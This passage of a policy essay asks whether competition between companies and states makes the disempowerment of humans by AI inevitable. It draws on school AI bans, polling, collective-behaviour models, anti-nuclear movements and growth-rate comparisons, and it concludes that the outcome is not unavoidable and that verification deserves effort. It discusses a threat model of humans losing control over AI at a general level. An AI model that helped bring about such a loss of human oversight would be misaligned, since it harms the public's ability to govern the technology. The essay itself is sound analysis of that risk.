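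School districts have restricted AI without a strike. In September 2026 New York City announced a ban on the use of generative AI by elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). These are the two largest districts in the United States, and their decisions show that public institutions can refuse a technology that companies promote heavily. But a school district doesn't go bankrupt if a neighbouring district uses more AI, and students can still use chatbots at home. These restrictions are much weaker evidence about companies and armies, which face the competition that the first premise describes.

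Public opinion would support stronger action. In October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). But the poll measured opinions, not willingness to make sacrifices, and people who think AI is moving too fast may still use it every day and vote on other issues.

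Political scientists disagree about how much influence such majorities have. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes. After accounting for the preferences of rich people and organized interests, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway. A majority would find it hard to win a slowdown in AI, since the companies have a lot at stake and each voter has only a little to gain by campaigning.

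A quiet public can also become active with little warning. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99, so all 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion instead needs two, only one person riots. The two crowds are so similar that it would be hard to tell them apart with a survey beforehand. Low levels of protest today and high levels of concern are therefore both poor evidence of whether the public will act.

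### One global path or several national ones

Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global and permanent. Jedlička thinks countries are more likely to follow separate paths, and the history of nuclear power supports this. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The movements' influence depended heavily on how open each political system was to outsiders and how easily the government could carry out its plans. France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Both countries are rich, trade freely with each other and knew about the same technology.

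Dafoe would expect differences like this to disappear if they became expensive enough. Britain kept local electricity systems that suited its tradition of local government until they cost too much, and then built a national grid. Dafoe also thinks people often exaggerate path dependence, because one technology is usually much more practical than the others. The railway example fits both views, because trains run about equally well on tracks of slightly different widths, so an early decision could settle the matter for good. A decision to keep people in control of AI would be harder to sustain if it were very costly.

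How long a country could hold out depends on how much growth it gives up by keeping people in control. Suppose a country that keeps people in control grows by 3 percent a year. If a rival that doesn't grows by 4 percent, the rival's economy will become 27 percent larger relative to the first country's over 25 years. The first country could probably tolerate that. If the rival grows by 10 percent, its economy will become about five times as large relative to the first country's, and the first country may be in the position of Japan in 1853. Nobody knows which growth rate is closer to the truth. If AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies did, the gap will at least open slowly.

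A world where countries took different paths would be safer than one where they all took the same path only if some of the countries that kept people in control could protect themselves. A large group of them could trade mainly with each other, share the cost of defence and refuse to buy from countries that gave up human control. A small country acting by itself would have to hope its rivals left it alone.

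### Tendency and inevitability

Research strengthens the claim that competition pushes companies and states to give up human control. The pressure is strongest where a lead is valuable, cheating is hard to detect and no common rule applies. All three conditions seem to hold for military AI and much advanced AI development. But the claim that this pressure always prevails is nearly refuted, because states have given up weapons and democracies have given up technologies that their rivals kept. It is still unclear whether the pressure would prevail with AI, because AI may give a larger advantage than anything people have refused before.

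The public is already resisting, so the claim that it won't is false. The claim that resistance won't be effective is true only for people who can no longer withhold something that companies or governments need and can't vote their government out. The prediction that all countries will follow the same path holds only if dropping human control gives such a large advantage that no group of countries could keep humans in control and still compete.

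The case that the outcome is unavoidable would be stronger if companies with strict human control kept losing customers to companies without it, or if large and lasting public movements had no effect on AI policy in any democracy. It would be weaker if rival states accepted inspections of their most advanced AI, or if a country with strict rules kept up with its competitors for decades.

Believing that the outcome is unavoidable lowers the priority of every structural risk, because it implies that no effort could reduce any of them. The research doesn't justify that belief. Extra effort would probably achieve most on verification, since detecting cheating sooner makes restraint easier under almost any payoffs, and rivals who don't trust each other can still agree to inspections. Another general argument about whether there is an AI race would add little.

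The legal form of a slowdown also deserves research. A private agreement between companies would need an antitrust exemption that Congress may never grant, and it would exclude the public. A law that applied to every company would need no exemption, and the subscribers who are suing say they don't object to companies asking the government for such a law.
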